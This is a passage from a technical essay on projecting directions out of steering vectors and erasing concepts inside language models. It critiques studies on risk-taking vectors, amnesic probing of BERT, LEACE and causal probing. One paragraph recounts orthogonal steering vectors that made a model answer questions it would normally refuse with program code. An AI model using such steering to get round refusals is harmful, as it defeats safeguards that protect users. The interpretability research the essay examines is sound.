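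The 32% is an average that gives more weight to precise measurements, so it does not mean that a third of the effect is genuine. Dividing the average effect after removal by the average effect before it gives 14%, and the median across methods is 17%. Among the vectors built for the card task, those from the command that mentions flipping as many cards as possible kept 17% of their effect, while those from statements of an intention to follow "a gain-seeking strategy" kept 37%. Most importantly, the family's remaining effect was never distinguishable from that of random vectors, even at eight times the normal steering strength. The effect of the own-choice vectors stayed far above that level at normal strength and above.

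The lengths of the remainders were poor predictors of the loss of steering effect. In one case, a removal shortened a task-instruction vector by only 5% but reduced its effect by 59%. A small loss of length can correspond to a sizeable removed component, which in this case was 31% as long as the original vector, by Pythagoras's theorem. Removing a random direction with that much overlap would be expected to reduce the effect by about 10%, so the removed component was unusually effective for its size. Rescaling the remainder to the original length would only raise the retained effect from 41% to 43%.

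### Is choosing more cards a shortcut?

Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the task instructions changed behaviour mostly through wording about quantities rather than through a disposition to take risks. This conclusion depends on treating "choose larger quantities" as a shortcut. But in the card task, turning more cards is taking more risk, and psychologists use the number of cards turned as a direct measure of risk-taking. Any vector that makes a model bolder in this game has to raise that number. If boldness works by making larger numbers more attractive, the preference for larger numbers is a mediator, and removing it would hide a real effect of boldness.

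Good evidence also supports the shortcut reading. Directions built from sentences about printing more copies out of a preference for large numbers raise the game scores, even though those sentences involve no risk. In all four models, the vector for the command to take maximum risks was closer to the "many cards" direction (cosines of 0.24 to 0.45) than to the vector for the intention to seek gains (0.10 to 0.38), although seeking gains was also an instruction about risk.

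The own-choice vectors provide the best evidence against the worry about mediation. They still raised the number of cards turned after the quantity directions were removed, so the removal did not simply disable the model's ability to choose a larger number. But they are an imperfect comparison because they may not represent boldness either. The researchers built them by contrasting boards where a model would turn many cards with boards where it would turn few. A board with few loss cards invites more turns, so such a vector might make the current board seem safer. Vectors built from one game also had only 7% as much effect on the other game as that game's own vectors, which is hard to reconcile with a general appetite for risk.

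In both games the riskier answer is the larger number, so neither can show whether a vector represents boldness or large quantities. A reversed version could, for example one where the model has to say how many cards it would leave face down. A vector for boldness should then lower the answer, while a vector for large quantities should raise it.

The task instructions seem to carry more than quantities, because their vectors kept about two thirds of their effect on the self-report questionnaires after the quantity component was removed. What remained could change how a model describes itself but not how many cards it turns. This supports the narrower claim that the instructions did not affect behaviour through the same component that affected self-reports. It doesn't show that the quantity component was unrelated to risk-taking in the game.

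Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that twelve directions cannot cover every shortcut. They argue that any shortcuts they missed would make the retained effect too large, so their conclusion is, if anything, understated. That is true of missed shortcuts, but if one of the twelve directions is part of the concept, projecting it out makes the retained effect too small.

### One family at a time or all together

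They also projected the families of vectors out of each other. Removing the families that affect self-reports from the vectors that affect behaviour left 97% of the task-instruction vectors' effect on behaviour and 92% of the own-choice vectors' effect. The task-instruction vectors kept 102% of their effect on self-reports after the own-choice vectors were removed from them. So the components that affected behaviour were largely separate from those that affected self-reports.

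The vectors that changed self-reports were less separate. Risk dispositions kept an average of 72% of their effect when the researchers removed one of the other two families, but only 7% when they removed both. For personality profiles, the figures were 76% and 33%.

If the two removed families had each accounted for a separate part of the effect, the losses would have added up. Two losses of 28% would leave 44%, and two losses of 24% would leave 52%. The actual losses were considerably larger. A small example shows how that can happen. Let v = (1, 0) be the steering vector, with the readout also (1, 0), and remove

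p = (0.5, 0.87) and q = (0.5, −0.87)

The directions p and q each have a cosine of 0.5 with v, so removing either one leaves 75% of the effect. But p + q = (1, 0), which is v, so removing both leaves none of the effect.

The task instructions show a milder version of this pattern. Removing either of the other two families alone reduced the instructions' effect on self-reports to 93%, and removing both reduced it to 51%.

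Joint removal can also delete too much, as in the earlier example of two estimates of text length. The vectors for personality profiles and risk dispositions overlap heavily, so some of what joint removal deleted might have been incidental.

### A removal that kept the effect

Projecting out a correlated direction can also be worthwhile when it leaves the steering effect intact. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) built a vector that makes language models explain things by analogy. The vector is the mean difference between prompts for an analogy and prompts for a technical explanation. On 300 test topics, steering Gemma-2-9B-IT with it raised a combined score for analogy, fluency and relevance from 3.22 to 3.94 out of 5, while random vectors of the same length left the score at 3.22.

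At about twice the normal steering strength, Gemma began to repeat the word "imagine". The vector had a component along the direction that makes the model output that word. Xu projected out the output directions of "imagine" and several related words, including "think", "like" and "metaphor". This shortened the vector by only 1 to 5%. At normal strength, the original vector and the remainder worked about equally well. At double strength, Gemma wrote "imagine" 37 to 40 times in an answer with the original vector, compared with 3 to 6 times with the remainder.

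The shared component was therefore harmless at one strength but ruinous at another, a difference that can't be seen from a single retention figure. The readout formula can't capture it either, because it describes only small pushes. When a push is large enough for one word to dominate, the model writes that word, which makes the same word more likely to come next. Steering with the remainder at three times the normal strength or more could also make the model get stuck, though on other words, such as "okay" and "picture".

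Xu infers from the small loss of length that the vector mainly represents meaning rather than particular words, but this inference is unreliable because one of the risk-taking vectors lost most of its effect when it lost only 5% of its length. The steering results are better evidence, but they show only that steering doesn't depend on these few words. By the formula for random overlap, a loss of 1 to 5% in length would leave 90 to 98% of the effect even if the removed directions were arbitrary. The vector might still represent an instruction to use analogies, or an everyday tone, instead of analogical thinking.

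### A removal that took out the working part

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, used projection to show that a steering vector worked because of the part they removed. They steered three models toward 20 targets, such as mentioning cats, sounding angry, using emoji or refusing to answer. Many researchers build steering vectors from texts that already show the behaviour. Ye and colleagues suspected that the activation just before the behaviour begins is a better source.

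To test this, they took vectors averaged over existing answers, with or without the prompts, and projected out a direction estimated from the moment before the behaviour. Each score below is the fraction of outputs that both showed the target behaviour and remained readable.

| Source of the vector | Model | Before | After | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | Gemma-2-9B | 0.281 | 0.208 | 74% |
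| Answers only | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.119 | 0.087 | 73% |
| Answers only | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.193 | 0.123 | 64% |
| Prompts and answers | Gemma-2-9B | 0.521 | 0.305 | 59% |
| Prompts and answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.231 | 0.149 | 65% |
| Prompts and answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.527 | 0.334 | 63% |

Every vector became weaker. Ye and colleagues emphasize that vectors from prompts and answers lost more, 8 to 22 percentage points compared with 3 to 7 for the others. But these vectors also started with higher scores. As a fraction of the original score, the difference in loss is clear only in Gemma and almost disappears in Qwen.

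The losses would be expected even if the theory about timing were wrong, because the removed direction was itself built to produce the same behaviour. Removing it would weaken the vector anyway, as projecting courtesy out of politeness did. A fairer test would remove another direction that produces the behaviour and has the same cosine with the original vector, but comes from a different moment.

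The evidence that doesn't use projection is stronger. In 16 tasks with a definite answer, such as giving the opposite of a word, vectors taken just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over texts that already contained it. In these tasks, the model has finished its work once the answer appears, so texts with answers contain little of the preparation. This makes it plausible that the projection removed something the models need, although the projection alone couldn't show that.

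In the same paper, a drastic removal helped. Ye and colleagues took the activation for a prompt with an instruction, some examples and an unfinished answer, and subtracted the activation for the unfinished answer and its question alone. This is a subtraction between matched texts, not a projection, but it also aims to remove what is shared. In Gemma, the difference had an average cosine of only 0.24 with the original activation, so little of the original direction was left. Yet for vectors made by averaging, the success rate rose from 29% to 86%, compared with 60% when ordinary contrasting examples were subtracted instead.

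### Orthogonal vectors with the same effect

When two vectors a and b are already orthogonal, projecting b out of a removes nothing, so retention is 100% whether or not they act through the same readout. High retention alone therefore doesn't show that the vectors work in different ways, although it is often taken to mean that a doesn't depend on whatever b does.

Kocielnik and colleagues cite an extreme case from 2024, in which researchers found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that each made a small language model write program code. The researchers started with one such vector for Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions. They then trained new vectors one at a time to produce the same activations eight layers later, projecting out all the vectors found so far after each training step. When they asked the model a question it would normally refuse, vector after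 vector made it reply with code instead. The effect began to fail only when the number of vectors reached the high 800s.

It may seem that 800 orthogonal vectors must stand for 800 different things, but one readout is enough. Let r be a readout of length 1, and let v₁, v₂ and so on be orthogonal vectors of length 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the components of r along these vectors cannot add up to more than the squared length of r:

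(r · v₁)² + (r · v₂)² + … ≤ 1

If all 800 orthogonal vectors have the same cosine c with the readout, then 800c² ≤ 1, so c can be as large as 1/√800, or about 0.035. Steering by the same amount along any of these vectors then has the same effect on the output, and projecting one out of the others leaves them unchanged.

Steering this way is weaker for a given length. With a cosine of 0.035 to the readout, a push has to be about 28 times as long as one along the readout itself to have the same effect. The 2024 vectors fit this pattern to some extent. The first had a length of 7, while the later ones needed about 20 and stopped working when the researchers shortened them to 7. If the first vector had a cosine of 0.10 with the readout, the others would need 0.035 to match its effect at nearly three times the length, which is just what the bound allows.

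The average of the first 20 vectors also made the model write code, which fits a shared readout, but only after it was scaled back up. Averaging 20 orthogonal vectors of length 20 gives a vector of length 20/√20, or about 4.5, and even a single one of the original vectors fails to make the model write code at that length.

The bound shows only that hundreds of orthogonal vectors with the same effect do not require hundreds of mechanisms. It doesn't prove that the model has a single readout for code. A cosine of 0.035 is not far above the 0.022 typical of a random vector in 2,048 dimensions, so the training probably also selected vectors that disturb the model little in other ways. The effects of adding such long vectors are unlikely to be linear. For some other behaviours, such as posing science problems, the rescaled averages worked less reliably.

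The same caution applies to the risk-taking vectors. When Kocielnik and colleagues projected the task-instruction and own-choice vectors out of each other, both kept about 92% of their effect on behaviour, which they interpret as support for distinct components. The vectors are distinct, but for a given prompt and layer, every small push that changes the card score acts through the same readout, so both families must have some component along it.

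Two vectors can affect the same readout without using the same computation. Suppose the readout is (1, 1) and the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One later unit might add the two coordinates, or two separate units might each read one. Small pushes have the same effects in both cases, as does every projection. Larger pushes could distinguish the two cases. If a single unit adds the coordinates and its output levels off, pushing along both vectors at once will do less than the sum of their separate effects. With two units, each can level off without affecting the other.

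Researchers can also compare what the two vectors change in later layers, because checking for overlap only where the vectors are added can miss similar effects further on. The 2024 vectors were orthogonal in the layer where the researchers added them, but training made them produce similar activations eight layers later.

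## Erasing a concept inside the model and reading the change

Projection can also remove a concept from the activations of a running model. If the output then gets worse, researchers often infer that the model relied on the concept. To first order, projecting a unit direction a out of an activation h changes an output with readout r by

−(a · h)(r · a)

The change in output from erasing a concept direction a depends on whether later layers are sensitive to a and on how much of a the activation contained. The input therefore determines the size of the change to the activation, whereas in steering the experimenter chooses it. For example, with the readout (1, 0), projecting out (1, 0) lowers the output by 2 if the activation was (2, 1) and by 5 if it was (5, 1).

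### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure and used it to ask which grammatical properties BERT uses when it predicts words. For a property such as part of speech, the steps are:

1. Train a linear probe to check that the activations contain the property.
2. Remove the property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
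3. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the network and measure how often it predicts the right word.
4. Repeat the test with the same number of random directions. If these do as much harm, the drop is no evidence that BERT uses the property.
5. Attach a vector for the correct label to each edited activation and retrain the part of the network that predicts words. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the drop.

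The random directions control for general damage, and the restored labels test whether the removal was selective. The table shows results for BERT's last layer, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before the removal was 94%.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) | With labels restored (%) |
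| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical role | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |

A probe predicted with 85% accuracy whether a word started a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing. Yet removing this information from BERT slightly improved its predictions. A probe can therefore detect information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

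When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, removing information about 12 parts of speech lowered its accuracy from 57% to 33%, but unevenly. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners (such as "the"), but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. For example, BERT now predicted "rotate" instead of "and". English has few conjunctions, so knowing that the hidden word is a conjunction narrows the choice much more than knowing that it is a noun. Removing random directions left accuracy at 73% on conjunctions and 84% on determiners, so general damage doesn't explain this pattern.

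Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a full recovery in the label test doesn't prove that INLP removed only the property, because the model can learn to use the label during retraining to make up for other losses. They also warn that the probes may rely on features that merely correlate with the property, and Kumar and colleagues later proved that this can happen.

### Replications with smaller removals

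INLP deletes so many dimensions that its effects are hard to interpret. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech test with LEACE, which removes far fewer dimensions. They edited one layer of BERT at a time. INLP did the most harm at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11 of 12.

Elazar and colleagues had also found that, after subtracting the effect of random removal, the effect was largest at layer 11 when BERT could see the word. When the word was hidden, the effect was largest around layer 3 and at layer 12. So even for one concept in one model, the layer where removal has the largest effect depends on the task.

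The most direct replication since then is *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025), which runs the whole procedure on BERT with three erasure methods. Each cell gives the percentage of words predicted correctly after removing the property, followed by the percentage after removing the same number of random directions.

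| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical role | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal did more harm every time, and restoring the labels brought accuracy back to about 97%. Both methods again did most of their damage to function words such as determiners and conjunctions.

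INLP's failures are partly due to the control. For grammatical role, INLP removed 779 directions, but 779 random directions span all 768 dimensions of BERT's activations, so the random removal deleted everything. INLP's directions overlap, so removing them deletes fewer dimensions. In a companion test with hidden words, removing 738 of them reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425. A fair control would remove as many independent dimensions as INLP does. Even then, INLP would be uninformative here, because a model with 9% accuracy has lost far more than grammar.

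The choice of eraser also changes how much BERT seems to rely on the 12 parts of speech. Accuracy fell by 32 points in the original study, 21 in the INLP replication, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Mean projection and LEACE delete the same subspace, but LEACE fills it in with the best linear prediction from the rest of the activation. If that prediction is good enough for BERT's task, accuracy hardly falls, even if BERT normally uses the deleted part. The 4-point drop with LEACE may therefore understate BERT's reliance on part of speech.

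In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured the quality of such edits directly. BERT had to choose between "lock" and "locks" after phrases like "the boy with the keys", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". They trained separate probes to check whether an edit fully changed the subject's grammatical number (completeness) and whether it left the other noun's number alone (selectivity). No method did well on both at every layer. Removing the subject's number with INLP or a related method was far less reliable than switching it from singular to plural or back. They did not test LEACE.

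### Scrubbing every layer

Erasing a concept at one layer doesn't stop later layers from computing it again. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. To prevent this, Belrose and colleagues introduced concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. They fit an eraser to the first layer's activations, apply it, run the next layer on the result, and fit the next eraser to that layer's output. Fitting every eraser to the unedited model would be easier but might miss some of the concept, because each erasure changes the activations that later layers produce.

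The LEACE paper compares LEACE with spectral removal (SAL) because INLP would reduce the output to gibberish if applied at every layer. The table shows the language models' prediction error, in bits per byte of text, after each method removed part-of-speech information from every layer. The last column shows the error when predictions use only the overall frequency of each token.

| Model | Unedited | Random removal | LEACE | Spectral removal | Frequencies only |
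| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that these models depend heavily on part of speech, and that spectral removal would have exaggerated this dependence because it damages other features. The last column suggests that LEACE exaggerates it too. A model that had lost only part of speech could still predict common words more often than rare ones, so it should do no worse than predictions based on word frequencies alone. But even with LEACE, Pythia 12B and two of the other three Pythia models did worse, so at least part of the increase must come from damage to the computation.

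At the first layer, the two erasers delete the same directions and so leave the same information, but they arrange it differently, which affects how a frozen network processes it. The extra error from spectral removal therefore probably comes more from a poor fit between the edited activations and the network than from lost information. Belrose and colleagues say that scrubbing still needs tests on much narrower concepts than part of speech.

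### Measuring erasure when concepts are correlated

Researchers usually check an erasure by testing whether the edited activations still predict the concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that this check can reject a perfect erasure. In the paper's example, a language model produces only two verb forms, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30%. One coordinate of its activations represents number (singular or plural) and the other represents which verb to use.

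Deleting the number coordinate is the right way to erase number, but the verb coordinate still reveals it, because "go" is always singular and "walk" always plural. The remaining activation carries 0.88 bits of information about number, as much as before the deletion. To reduce this to zero, an eraser would also have to delete the choice of verb. LEACE would do this by moving the activations for both verbs to the same point.

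Guerner and colleagues avoid the problem by breaking the correlation. They split each activation into a concept part, which lies along the erased direction, and a non-concept part at right angles to it. They then combine the concept part from one text with the non-concept part from another, chosen independently, and have the model predict a word from the combination. In the example, combining the "walk" part with random number parts gives "walks" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time. The "go" part also gives a singular form 70% of the time. The choice of verb no longer predicts number, so the erasure correctly gets a perfect score.

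Let I(C; H) be the information that the whole activation carries about the concept in the model's next word, such as whether that word is singular. Let I_q be the same kind of quantity for the mixed activations. Their three main measures are:

erasure = 1 − I_q(C; non-concept part) / I(C; H)

encapsulation = I_q(C; concept part) / I(C; H)

reconstruction = [I_q(C; concept part) + I_q(C; non-concept part)] / I(C; H)

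Erasure, encapsulation and reconstruction should all be close to 1. High erasure means the non-concept part no longer affects the concept. High encapsulation means the concept part is enough to determine the concept. Reconstruction measures whether the two parts together account for the original information.

The experiments used LEACE to find one direction for each concept. For verbal number and French grammatical gender, they measured the next word. For restaurant reviews, they added a prompt such as "The food was" and measured whether the next adjective was positive or negative. The "ordinary erasure" column gives the usual measure, without mixing.

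| Concept and model | Ordinary erasure | Erasure | Encapsulation | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal number, GPT-2 large | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Verbal number, Llama 2 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Grammatical gender, French GPT-2 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Food sentiment, GPT-2 large | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Ambiance sentiment, GPT-2 large | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

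The measures differ most for food. The ordinary measure indicates that the erasure mostly failed, while the new one indicates that it mostly worked and that what remained was information correlated with food, perhaps because restaurants with good food also tend to have good service. For ambiance, the erased direction hardly affected the model's choice of adjective (an encapsulation of 0.09), even though the ordinary measure suggests that the erasure was almost completely successful.

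Reconstruction equals encapsulation plus one minus erasure, so a high score is easy to misread. A direction unrelated to the concept would score 0 on both erasure and encapsulation, but a perfect 1 on reconstruction. This is why French gender scores slightly higher on reconstruction than verbal number in GPT-2 large, despite doing worse on the other two measures.

Two further measures cover the information about the next word that is unrelated to the concept. For verbal number in GPT-2 large, the non-concept part kept all of this information. Across all the concepts and models, it kept 83% on average, so LEACE damaged some of this information.

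Mixing parts of two activations can also control a model's output. Guerner and colleagues replaced the concept part of an activation with the concept part from a text of the opposite grammatical number (singular or plural). GPT-2 large and Llama 2 then chose the requested verb form almost as often as they had chosen the correct form before the replacement. The method failed for French gender. On a benchmark of restaurant reviews that people had edited to change one opinion, replacing the concept part also predicted the effects of the edits better than deleting it. When BERT predicted ratings on a five-star scale, the error in the direction of the effect was 0.77 with deletion and 0.58 with replacement. For GPT-2, both methods were nearly useless, with errors of 0.99 or more.

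This approach's weakness is that the mixtures may be activations that no text would produce. It also evaluates a direction but doesn't search for a better one, because optimizing the measures directly would take too much computation.

### Comparing erasure with known effects

The LIBERTy benchmark is a stricter test because its texts come from a known causal model. Toker and colleagues judge other methods against its pairs of original and regenerated texts, which they call structural counterfactuals. LEACE's estimates of how symptoms affect a diagnosis had almost twice the error of the best method's.

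LEACE also ranked the effects no better than guessing would. Given two possible changes to the same text, its estimates agreed with the reference about which had the larger effect 46% of the time, compared with 75% for the best method. LEACE did somewhat better on averages over the whole dataset, where it correctly identified two of the three most influential symptoms for one of the models.

Toker and colleagues used LEACE only for symptoms, because a symptom can be absent. Every person has some value for gender or occupation, so erasing either one does not correspond to any obvious state. For example, a prediction made after erasing gender cannot be compared with the prediction for a person who has no gender.

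LEACE instead produces an average, which depends on the dataset. Suppose men's activations have a value of 1 along the gender direction, women's have −1, and 80% of the people are women. The average is −0.6, and LEACE moves everyone's value to that average. This shifts each man's value by 1.6 and each woman's by only 0.4, so gender seems to matter four times as much for men. In a dataset with equal numbers of men and women, both shifts would be 1.

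This also affects symptoms. If 30% of patients have a headache, coded as 1 for present and 0 for absent, LEACE sets every patient's value to 0.3. That lowers the value by only 0.7 for patients with a headache and raises it by 0.3 for patients without one.

For a concept with two values, a better neutral point is halfway between them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) applies this to individual neurons that help a model classify statements as true or false, setting zero signal at the midpoint between a neuron's activations for a true statement and a matching false one. This midpoint doesn't depend on how common each value is, but finding it requires matched pairs. A concept with more than two values, such as occupation, has no natural midpoint, so it is clearer to report the effect of changing one value to another.

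### Erasing a model's sense of correctness

A study of how models represent whether an answer is correct shows how easily erasure can seem to prove more than it does. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained linear probes on 11 language models to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to questions about common misconceptions. A correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one 80 to 97% of the time. They then ran three kinds of intervention:

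- Steering Qwen2-7B along the probe direction changed its error rate from 61% at the most negative strength to 52% at the most positive. Random directions changed it by less than a point.
- Erasing the direction in five models reduced detection of correct answers to chance, at 48 to 51%.
- Distributed alignment search learned a subspace such that swapping its contents between a correct and an incorrect answer would flip the prediction. In five models it worked best with one to five dimensions, and in four of them it got worse with 32.

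Cho and colleagues conclude from steering that the direction affects the output, from erasure that it is necessary for detection, and from the search that the causal effect fits in at most five dimensions. They stress that erasure cannot show how many dimensions the model uses, because removing one direction is enough to make a linear classifier fail even if the model uses eight.

The erasure result is even weaker evidence that the direction affects the model's answers. It shows only that a classifier detects the concept no better than chance after erasure, which is what the eraser is designed to achieve. To show that the model needs the direction, the researchers would have to erase it and measure the model's answers, as in amnesic probing. The steering result does concern the model's answers, and it is the strongest evidence of the three.

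The direction also seems specific to its dataset. The correctness direction found in another question-and-answer dataset was nearly orthogonal to this one, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. Erasing one would therefore barely change the other. A researcher who erased the first direction and saw no change on the second dataset could wrongly conclude that the model does not use any representation of correctness.

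### Interpreting a drop

If performance falls after an erasure, the model may have used the concept, but the eraser may also have deleted something correlated with it. In the example with two verbs, LEACE deletes the choice of verb along with its number, and losing the choice of verb could cause most of the decline in the model's predictions. Restoring the correct labels helps to test this, as long as the later layers can't use them to compensate for other lost information. It is safer to fit the eraser to data in which the concept and its correlates are independent.

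The drop may also occur because erasure creates activations that the model never normally produces. In the test by Canby and colleagues, every English verb form is either singular or plural, which could be represented as −1 and 1. Erasure moves all of them to a point in between, where the model has had no reason to learn a sensible response. Later layers might treat that point as half plural or produce something unrelated to either form. The scrubbed Pythia models did worse than word frequencies alone, which suggests that this is a practical problem.

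Replacing the concept's value with its value from another input reduces this risk, because the model has produced each part of the edited activation before, though perhaps not in that combination. If performance falls after an erasure but the model responds normally to a replacement, damage probably explains much of the drop. If replacing singular with plural makes the model switch to plural verbs, that is much more specific evidence that the model uses the concept than a general loss of accuracy would be.

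### Interpreting no drop

An erasure that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, since the model may have other copies of the information. Suppose two tokens each carry a value of 1 when the subject is plural, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Erasing both values reduces the output to 0, but erasing only one leaves it at 1, so testing the tokens one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

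LEACE removes every linear copy of a concept from the activations it edits, so any remaining copies must be elsewhere or in nonlinear form. They could be in unedited tokens, such as the special marker tokens that Elazar and colleagues left unchanged in BERT. The model may also have used the information before the layer where it was erased. Removing phrase boundaries at BERT's last layer didn't harm word prediction, but when words were hidden, removing the starts of phrases at layers 5 and 7 reduced accuracy. A researcher should therefore test several layers before concluding that a model doesn't use a concept.

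Backup components in a network, such as attention heads (units that move information between tokens), can be hard to detect by removing one component at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight heads in GPT-2 small that were already known to take over when three main heads fail. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely distinguished these backups from other heads. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time. Ranking heads by how much more they mattered once the main heads were removed raised this to 94%.

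A removal can also have a small effect without any backup, because other parts of the network were counteracting what it removed. Ahmad and colleagues found many neurons that counteract a model's true-or-false judgement in proportion to the signal from an earlier neuron. If the earlier neuron adds 5 to the score for the right answer and a later one subtracts 2 in response, removing the earlier neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3. That is the correct total effect, but it understates the neuron's own contribution. This experiment concerned single neurons, but the same could happen when a researcher erases a concept direction.

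Searching for a backup can make a negative result more convincing. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models used to distinguish living from non-living things, then repeated the search on what was left. The second search found almost nothing that could do the same job. The paper notes that it could have missed a backup spread across many connections, or one that works only on other kinds of text.
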